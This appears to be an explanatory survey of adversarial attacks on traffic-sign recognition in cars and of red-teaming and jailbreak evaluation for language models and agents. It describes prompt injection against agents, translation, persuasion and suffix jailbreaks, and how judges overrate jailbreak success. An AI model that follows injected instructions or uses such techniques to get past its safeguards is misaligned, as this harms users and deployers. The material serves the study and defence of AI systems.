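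Their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), dealt with the stickers directly. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign and shrunk it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. A car has to find the sign in a whole street scene, so Lu and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no counts for the videos and wrote that the effects were too strong to need significance testing.

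Lu and colleagues speculated about several reasons for the difference but did not test them separately. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector's boxes are never exact, so a pattern appears in a slightly different part of the box each time. A tiny picture also gives the attacker fewer pixels to change, and a detector can use the sign's surroundings too.

The second paper is good evidence that the stickers did not work on ordinary detectors, but weak evidence about how hard detectors are to fool, because Evtimov and colleagues had designed the stickers to fool two sign classifiers, not the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

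### Stop signs designed to fool detectors

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted RP2 to attack YOLOv2. The attack lowers the highest probability of "stop sign" in any of the detector's boxes. The body-patch attack by Thys and colleagues a year later also lowers the highest score in any box.

The researchers' first patterns failed whenever the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted, so they placed and rotated the sign at random while searching for patterns. They also stopped penalizing large changes and instead penalized speckled patterns, because these had lost their effect at a distance.

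The researchers tested both a full-size poster that covered the sign and a pair of stickers placed on it. They filmed for several seconds while approaching the sign from 30 feet (about 9 metres), then ran both detectors on the videos. The attack was white-box for YOLOv2 and black-box for Faster R-CNN. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| | YOLOv2, poster | YOLOv2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster | Faster R-CNN, stickers |
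|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Each figure comes from 209 to 249 frames. The paper gives no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so the attack may not have caused some of the misses. This matters most for the lowest figures. At about the same time, Chen and colleagues designed ShapeShifter to attack Faster R-CNN, also using posters in place of the sign.

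These attacks showed that a printed pattern could fool a detector from many viewpoints, but they did not show that a car would miss the sign. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 feet in about 0.7 seconds, so it would need to recognise the sign well before the point where the videos began. Eykholt and colleagues called the effect on a complete control system an open question.

They also expected a real car to act on what it detects in most frames, as Lu and colleagues had. Under that rule, the outdoor poster would have hidden the sign from a car using YOLOv2. But the detector still found the sign in 59 of the 215 frames, which would be enough for a car that acts on a single detection.

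### Thirty attempts on commercial cars

Ningfei Wang, then a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues tested published road-sign attacks on commercial cars and presented the results in 2025 at NDSS, a security conference. They first reproduced three of the attacks in the laboratory, with success rates close to or above the published ones. If an attack then failed on a car, bad printing or a coding mistake was unlikely to be the cause.

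Researchers tested attacks on four commercial car models. In 28 of the 30 combinations they tried, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Two combinations out of 30 are 6.67%, so the attacks that worked must have succeeded almost every time, and the 7% average doesn't mean that any given car has a 7% chance of being fooled. Wang and colleagues report 100% success against one function. An attacker who knew which cars had that weakness could rely on it, while someone attacking passing traffic at random would usually fail.

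The drop from 51.6% has several possible causes, which the comparison cannot separate. The original papers tested research models, which the attackers could often study in full, whereas the software in the cars was a black box. The cars also had different cameras and did more with each detection than label a single frame. The low rate does not set a limit on what attackers could achieve, because the attacks had been designed for other models. Attacks adapted to the target might do much better, as with defences for classifiers.

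UC Irvine (2025) announced the study in more alarming terms. Wang told the university that anyone with a graphics card, a colour printer and free software could make stickers to "foil TSR [traffic sign recognition] systems in autonomous vehicles". This fairly describes the cost of the stickers, but they would have had no effect with most of the cars and attacks tested.

### How a car's memory changes the odds

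Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures may be "spatial memorization", a design common in commercial sign-recognition systems. Once the system has recognised a sign, it stores the sign and its location, even if it fails to detect it in later frames.

This makes hiding a sign much harder than the success rate per frame suggests. Suppose the car gets 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack makes each one fail with probability p. If the chances are independent and one detection is enough, the sign stays hidden with probability

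p²⁰

An attack that works 90% of the time would hide the sign on 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of approaches. To hide it on half of them, the attack would have to work about 96.6% of the time.

For an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, memory is a help. If a fake sign fools the detector with probability q at each chance, the car accepts it with probability

1 − (1 − q)²⁰

When q is only 10%, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attack with a low success rate per frame can therefore fool the car on most approaches, but an attack meant to hide a sign usually fails even when its success rate per frame is high.

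The asymmetry depends on how many detections the car needs before it stores a sign. The table gives the chance of success over 20 independent frames under three rules.

| Detections needed to store a sign | Hiding a sign, 90% success per frame | Faking a sign, 10% success per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 (a majority) | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

The last row is the majority rule that both sides of the stop-sign dispute had in mind. If a manufacturer requires more detections, fake signs become less dangerous but hidden signs become more dangerous. No setting protects fully against both, although a better detector would reduce both risks.

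In real frames, successes and failures tend to come in runs, as they do with patches that hide people, so the frames are not independent. This makes hiding easier and faking harder than the first row of the table indicates. At the extreme, if all 20 frames succeed or fail together, the chances return to 90% and 10%. The direction of the effect is still clear, because extra frames can only give a car with this kind of memory more chances to store the sign.

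Wang and colleagues designed new measures of an attack's success against the whole sign-recognition system, taking the effect of memory into account. When they reassessed existing attacks with these measures, some results contradicted claims in the original papers. An attack that scores higher per frame can still be less effective against a car if its failures are scattered along the approach, because each failure gives the car another chance to store the sign.

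Memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures. It would not protect a car from a fake sign that its detector classified as real even once, or from a pattern that the detector misread throughout the approach. When such attacks failed, it was more likely because they did not transfer to the car's software.

### Earlier demonstrations on real cars

Some earlier tests on production cars had gone much better for the attackers. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues report that around 40% of their printed speed limit signs fooled a production car. The researchers worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and had no access to the car's software.

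That figure describes signs they had selected because they seemed likely to work. Expecting fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer, they used the following procedure to avoid printing hundreds of useless signs:

1. They computed about 1,500 altered signs against their own classifiers, with a penalty for any colour other than grey, so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage.
2. They showed each sign on a television screen, photographed it from various distances and angles, and ran a different classifier on the photographs.
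3. They kept the roughly 100 signs that this classifier got wrong from more than 90% of the viewpoints, counting only viewpoints from which it read the unaltered sign correctly.
4. They chose a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

They then drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what its sign-recognition system reported. The results for each sign were nearly the same on every lap, which rules out luck. A real attacker could also screen designs. But 40% is the success rate of the best few designs out of 1,500, so it is not comparable with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured for attacks they had not screened.

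Morgulis and colleagues counted a sign as successful if the car read the false speed limit they had chosen or if the system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected. They counted no reaction as a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid defence, but someone trying to hide a speed limit would have counted it as a success. The experiment is therefore good evidence that altered signs can make a production car misread a speed limit or disable its sign recognition, but it was not designed to measure how well they hide a speed limit from the car.

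In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee described a simpler attack with a larger effect. Researchers stuck two inches of tape on a speed limit sign, and the Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system in several Teslas misread it, causing the cars to speed up by 50 mph, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020). This is stronger evidence of harm than a wrong number on a dashboard, because the error changed how the car drove. The result covers only one alteration and one camera system, so it shows that the weakness existed but not how common it was.

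Mobileye replied, according to Fortune, that autonomous vehicles will use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps, as well as sensing. A map that gives the limit as 35 mph could show that a reading of 85 is wrong. But Mobileye was describing future vehicles, and the Teslas in the test had accelerated.

*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes how a traffic sign projected from a drone made a commercial driver-assistance system, the Mobileye 630 PRO, issue a false notification. Because the device reacts to a brief projection, an attacker who fakes a sign may need to succeed only once.

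### Fake signs disguised as street art

The best recent result on commercial cars also comes from faking signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors classify as traffic signs but people do not. Two of the researchers, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, are from the Irvine group. DiffSign steers the generator towards pictures that a detector labels as the chosen sign, and penalises features that would reveal the sign to people, such as the word "STOP". The pictures can include elements such as pandas and are meant to pass for graffiti or advertisements.

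The researchers tested DiffSign on one car from each of two leading brands, using a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign and a fake "Children Crossing" sign. They drove past each set-up ten times, with the picture either straight ahead or off to one side. An observer in the back seat checked whether the car's display showed the sign, which it did in 97% of all runs.

The researchers moved the car away after each run and made sure its memory was clear before the next. Otherwise, a single success could have made the following runs look successful too. In a test of whether an attack can hide a real sign, a car that remembered the sign from an earlier run would instead seem to resist the attack.

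The 97% success rate is far above the rate Wang and colleagues had found for older attacks, and the cars' software was again a black box. However, the test covered only two cars on one sunny afternoon. An attack counted as a success if a symbol appeared on the car's display, so the test does not show whether either car would have braked for a fake stop sign. One of the cars did not recognise stop signs at all.

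The disguise was only partly convincing. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought there was a real sign in the DiffSign pictures, compared with 90% for pictures of ordinary signs. Only 41% thought the DiffSign pictures were likely to appear in daily life, though that was about three times the share for two older attacks.

The researchers used a driving simulator to test whether a fake stop sign would make a self-driving car stop. The car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with three comparison attacks. The researchers attribute the difference to range. In outdoor tests with the YOLOv3 detector, DiffSign worked from up to 30 metres away, while one of the older attacks worked only from about 15 metres. The simulation also accounts for timing, which calculations based on memory alone leave out. A car that accepts a fake sign too late to respond will drive on.

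### Newer tests and whole driving systems

Several of the newest sign attacks have been tested physically, but on research models. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers repeated the RP2 attack by attaching two printed bars to a real 35 mph sign. They photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres and ran four ordinary classifiers on the pictures. The classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, so the 2017 attack can still work on newer classifiers at close range. Training the same four designs with a new defence raised this to 12 of 16. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the defence, so the improvement may not hold against them.

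*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an attack that places an infrared display in front of a sign. The attack had high success rates in most physical tests on a 30 km/h sign at distances of 5 to 20 metres. That range is more useful than a few metres, but the targets were again classifiers rather than cars.

An attack that often fools a car's detector may still not affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study in which attacks made the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time, yet had no effect once the researchers added tracking, planning and control. It also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

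## How red teams test language models

Failure is harder to define for a language model than for a self-driving car, which either brakes for a fake stop sign or doesn't. A model's answer can be partly harmful, or sound dangerous but be useless to a criminal, so a red team has to agree on what counts as a failure before it starts attacking.

### From scope to re-test

The security non-profit OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases, from planning to reporting and remediation. A bank, for example, could follow these phases before releasing an assistant that answers customers' questions, reads the invoices they upload and can transfer money.

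The red team and the bank first agree on the scope and the threat model. Possible attackers include a customer who types hostile messages and a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice and never speaks to the assistant. The team's effort should match the attackers it imitates. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, test methods must match the capabilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

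The team then needs access to the assistant, with or without its filters. Testing without filters shows what the model itself would do, while testing through the ordinary chat window shows what an attacker could get from the finished product. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company's public contests use models with their safeguards on. Its private contests sometimes use models without safeguards, and admit only vetted testers who sign non-disclosure agreements.

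Outside testers often get little time and limited access, which makes them more likely to miss failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer that let outside testers choose their own methods and did not log their prompts. But the developer's own experts then rated the severity of the results and wrote internal reports.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how Scale, a company that sells red teaming, judges a model's answers after the search. Graders score the request before they read the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent request look malicious. They then score the answer by what the user would still have to supply to do harm. The two scores together set the severity. A working scanner for security flaws is a medium finding if the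 user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation, since attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

The bank can respond to the team's report by retraining the model or adding a filter. It can also make customers confirm every transfer, which limits the damage if an attack still fools the model. The team then repeats the old attacks, tries new variations and checks that the assistant still answers ordinary questions. The variations matter because many published defences stopped only the attacks their designers had tried.

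Repeating an attack a few times is not enough to show that it now rarely works, because a model's answers vary. By the 3/n rule for random tests, the attack would have to fail about 60 times in a row for the team to be 95% confident that it now works at most 5% of the time.

### Expert testers and crowds

Experts can tell whether a dangerous answer would work, and they can pursue a promising lead for days. But they are scarce, and each knows only some fields and languages. Microsoft has tried to widen its pool of testers through an alliance of universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to do the work now that the targets are agents (models that use tools and take actions) instead of chatbots. Formal qualifications are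 a poor guide to skill, though. The best tester on Gray Swan's original platform, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an exercise at Anthropic in which 324 US crowdworkers recorded 38,961 attacks. In each attack, a worker talked to one of 12 models, without knowing which, usually for one to four turns. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

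The 12 models came in three sizes and four types, including one type trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models of this type became harder to attack as they got larger, but they based this on an automatic harmlessness score that the models had been trained to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. By those ratings, the hardest type to attack was one that generated 16 replies and offered only the least harmful, though it often resisted attacks by dodging the question.

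The attacks were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template with a few words changed. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also knew that asking the model to play a malicious character could work, but the published data contained no attacks of that kind.

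Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers. Even on ordinary topics, people often disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers re-read 1,000 of the conversations and judged, yes or no, whether each attack had succeeded. Agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

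### Models and programs as attackers

A language model can write far more tests than a crowd. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a three-step method:

1. One model writes questions.
2. The target, in this case a DeepMind chatbot, answers them.
3. A classifier marks the offensive answers.

The simplest version wrote 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer. Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning to minimise

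(1 − α) × L_reward + α × L_KL

L_reward falls as the classifier rates the answers more offensive, and L_KL rises as the question-writer drifts from its original style. A smaller α therefore allows more drift but produces more successes. With α at 0.3, over 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the same word because the question-writer kept exploiting one weakness. With α at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human attackers.

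About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method and at most 19% of those from the trained methods. Automated testing was therefore better at exposing failures a polite user might run into.

Other programs optimise an attack directly, like the automated searches that broke most of the language-model defences. With access to a model's weights, they can follow gradients, but these searches often produce nonsense strings that no ordinary user would type. Automated attacks are also fast. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated assessment that ran 674 attacks on one model and reported an 85% success rate. The paper classed only 401 of the attacks, or 59%, as full jailbreaks.

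*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that programs trained to attack language models still commonly repeat themselves. These programs also optimise for whatever their judge rewards. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), no human participant drew an answer that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be toxic, but the automated attacker did. However, one of the answers counted as a success was a polite reply about whether cats can be friends with people, which the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic. The program may have outperformed people partly because it was better at finding the classifier's mistakes.

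### The 2025 competition on AI agents

Public competitions attract many attackers and give them a reason to keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The institute sponsored it along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the 22 that participants attacked.

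In one red-teaming competition, participants did not know which model they were attacking. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios, each with a forbidden outcome and written criteria for success. An attacker might, for example, try to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. The organisers released new scenarios in four weekly waves and offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts could review appeals.

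Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every forbidden outcome it was tested on. The table shows success rates per session, which are higher than the rate per attempt, presumably because one session can include several attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Direct attack | Indirect attack | All |
|---|---|---|---|
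| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

In a direct attack, the user types the hostile message, while an indirect attack is a prompt injection hidden in material the agent reads. Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often overall, and the gap was widest for prohibited actions. They are also the greater worry for honest users, because their agents may follow an attacker's instructions.

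Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One template achieved 58% of the forbidden outcomes on Gemini 1.5 Flash with only the harmful request changed. More capable models were not reliably more secure.

The competition is strong evidence that determined people could break every agent tested. It is weaker evidence about which model was safest, because participants chose where to spend their time and improved with practice. For instance, OpenAI's o3 was added late, which may have raised the measured success rate of attacks against it.

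### One-off exercises and repeatable benchmarks

If a red team finds ten failures in one model and five in the next, the second model may be safer, or the team may have searched less effectively. A benchmark removes that doubt by running the same attacks on every model, but finding new kinds of failure still takes a red team.

The crowdworker exercise shows how a fixed test can mislead. Anthropic had earlier found that prompting its models with examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour made them less toxic on a standard set of inputs. When crowdworkers attacked the models live, Ganguli and colleagues found no discernible benefit from the prompt. They suggest the standard inputs may have been less hostile than the attackers'.

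Outsiders often cannot check one-off tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, give the example of a UK government institute that published results for five models without naming them. They argue for standard tests, though many benchmarks already existed. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but by March 2024 developers and testers had used only 12 of them on leading models.

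The organisers of the 2025 competition built a benchmark from its successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge, kept up to five for each pairing of a model with a forbidden outcome, 4,700 in all, and ran them on 19 models. A single attack per outcome broke the models on 20% to 60% of outcomes, and with ten attacks the figure approached 100% for most models. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been targets in the competition, so the attacks did not depend only on quirks of the original targets. Because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked, the figures are a poor guide to how often a new attack would succeed.

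The organisers planned to add attacks from later contests to the benchmark and to keep it private so that developers could not tune their models to it. Because the benchmark is private, outsiders have to trust whoever runs it.

### Safety rankings in late 2026

In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 private benchmarks, 78 reports on individual models and 19 public competitions, which supply attacks for the tests. Its benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%. In a November competition, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

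Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and according to Kahn, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a contest it launched in October 2026. Publishing every model's results by the same method leaves less room for favouritism but does not remove that interest.

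A low success rate per attempt can also hide the risk from repeated attempts. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that a different company, Arena, tested 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations. On average, the models complied in about 15% of single runs, and over five runs they complied at least once with 28.8% of requests. If each run had an independent 15% chance of compliance, that figure would have been 56%, so the risk was concentrated in certain requests and models.

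The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, counts excessive caution as well as harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, including one that tests whether refusals survive common attack techniques.

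Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models without safety filters, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. This is realistic, but a gap in results between the two groups may reflect the filters as much as the models. The firm launched the index alongside a list of risks drawn up with 26 partners, including the model developers NVIDIA and Microsoft and two companies that sell testing, Gray Swan and Scale.

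In September 2026 Scale ran its own test of whether models help with cyberattacks, giving six models 1,849 prompts written by people. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%. Scale sells such tests to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need more testing. The test also used single messages, although Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs.

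The percentages in these rankings are not comparable, because each test uses its own requests, attacks and judge. The cost of breaking a model's safeguards is easier to interpret. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one's safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

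### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to adversarially test the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory part of the Act, allows internal or independent testing, as appropriate, and calls for evaluations especially before a model first goes on the market.

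Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary code of practice or by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code's safety chapter, developers evaluate each identified risk, for example through benchmarks, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, according to CSET. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats evaluation as a task for the model's whole life and recognises the importance of continuously checking whether safeguards work, so a single red-team exercise before release would not be enough.

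The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that enforcement for models already on the market starts in 2027. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

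The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes incidents at AI labs as having led to the first test of enforcement by October. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Commission will probably have to rely heavily on the developers' own tests.

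## Re-scoring claimed jailbreaks

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that GPT-4 refused 99% of a set of harmful requests in English but complied with 43% of them in Scots Gaelic. They used Google Translate to put 520 requests into twelve languages and to turn the answers back into English. The attack worked best in languages with little training text. It succeeded on 53% of requests in Zulu, and an attacker who tried four such languages would have succeeded with at least one of them on 79% of requests.

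In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-tested the Scots Gaelic example from Yong and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was asked for dangerous instructions. The published answer stopped after the first few lines. Souly and colleagues sent the same request to the same version of GPT-4 three times and read the full answers. All three began much like the published one, but none contained any useful information.

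They repeated only one of the 520 requests, so this does not show that the 43% was wrong, but it does show how little an answer needed to contain to count as a success. Yong and colleagues recorded a success when GPT-4 engaged with the request on topic, so the 43% may be an accurate rate of engagement. In their abstract, they went further and said that the model provided "actionable items" 79% of the time. They acknowledged that the answers were less detailed than those from a popular English jailbreak.

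### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Souly and colleagues designed the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure whether an answer would help an attacker. It has 313 requests that leading models refuse and that have checkable answers. Older collections were put together less carefully. In AdvBench, which Yong and colleagues used, 24 of the 520 requests are for much the same thing, and some other collections include questions that models answer without a jailbreak.

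A language model acts as the judge and rates each answer in three ways, which combine into

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the program converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A long answer that is neither specific nor convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

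To test whether such scores match human judgement, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and took the median rating for each. The answers came from 17 jailbreaks and four models. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the first three models, so the researchers added Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Labelling stopped when the $2,500 budget ran out, by which point it covered all 17 jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Dolphin but only four for GPT-4.

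The table compares several automated judges with the human ratings. A positive bias means the judge scored answers as more harmful than people did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Bias | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for refusals | +0.48 | −0.39 |
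| Model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer is | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with written instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, as a small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The keyword search exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked and also ranked them partly in the opposite order from people, so a researcher who used it to pick the best jailbreak could easily have picked one of the worst. HarmBench, which other researchers released at about the same time, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, so the problem was with the older judges and not with automated judging in general. Even StrongREJECT was off by about 0.2 on average for answers that people had rated as at least partly harmful. The UK government's open library of evaluations includes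 a version of StrongREJECT.

### A few jailbreaks still worked

Souly and colleagues then scored 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. In their plain-language account, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), they write that many methods with reported success rates near 100% averaged below 0.2. These averages are not success rates, since an average of 0.2 could come from a few excellent answers or many poor ones.

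Some of the drop may also reflect better models. Computed suffixes, strings of text an attacker adds to the end of a request, still worked against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against the two newer models. Developers may have trained the newer models to resist such attacks.

The strongest methods used one language model to attack another, by repeatedly rewording the request (PAIR) or arguing for it (PAP). The best single method averaged between 0.72 and 0.74 on the three models. An attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged at least 0.95. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the highest of many imperfect scores is often one the judge overrated, but it gives no reason to think the models were safe.

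### The jailbreak tax

Many jailbreaks fail to produce useful answers because they make the model less capable. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, which answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting safety-trained models to answer tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o normally got 75% of these right, but less than 15% when the jailbreak used Base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where the jailbroken answers could be checked against known solutions. Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by up to 92%.

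This loss is much smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The strongest automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's performance by 2%. Many of the jailbreaks put the request in a cipher, which the weaker models often failed to decode.

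Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making models less useful. But choosing among given answers is easier than completing a long task, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 performed 40% worse.

### From 96% to 2.7%

Two years after StrongREJECT, the measured success of translation attacks again depended heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 AdvBench requests per model. It used three judges: a keyword search for refusals, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions, with any score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rate over the 150 request-model pairs for five of the attacks and for the unaltered requests.

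| Attack | Keyword search | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into four low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording by another model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Computed suffix (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Fictional story (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks when scored by keyword search and last when scored by Qwen3-30B. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but told the attacker nothing new.

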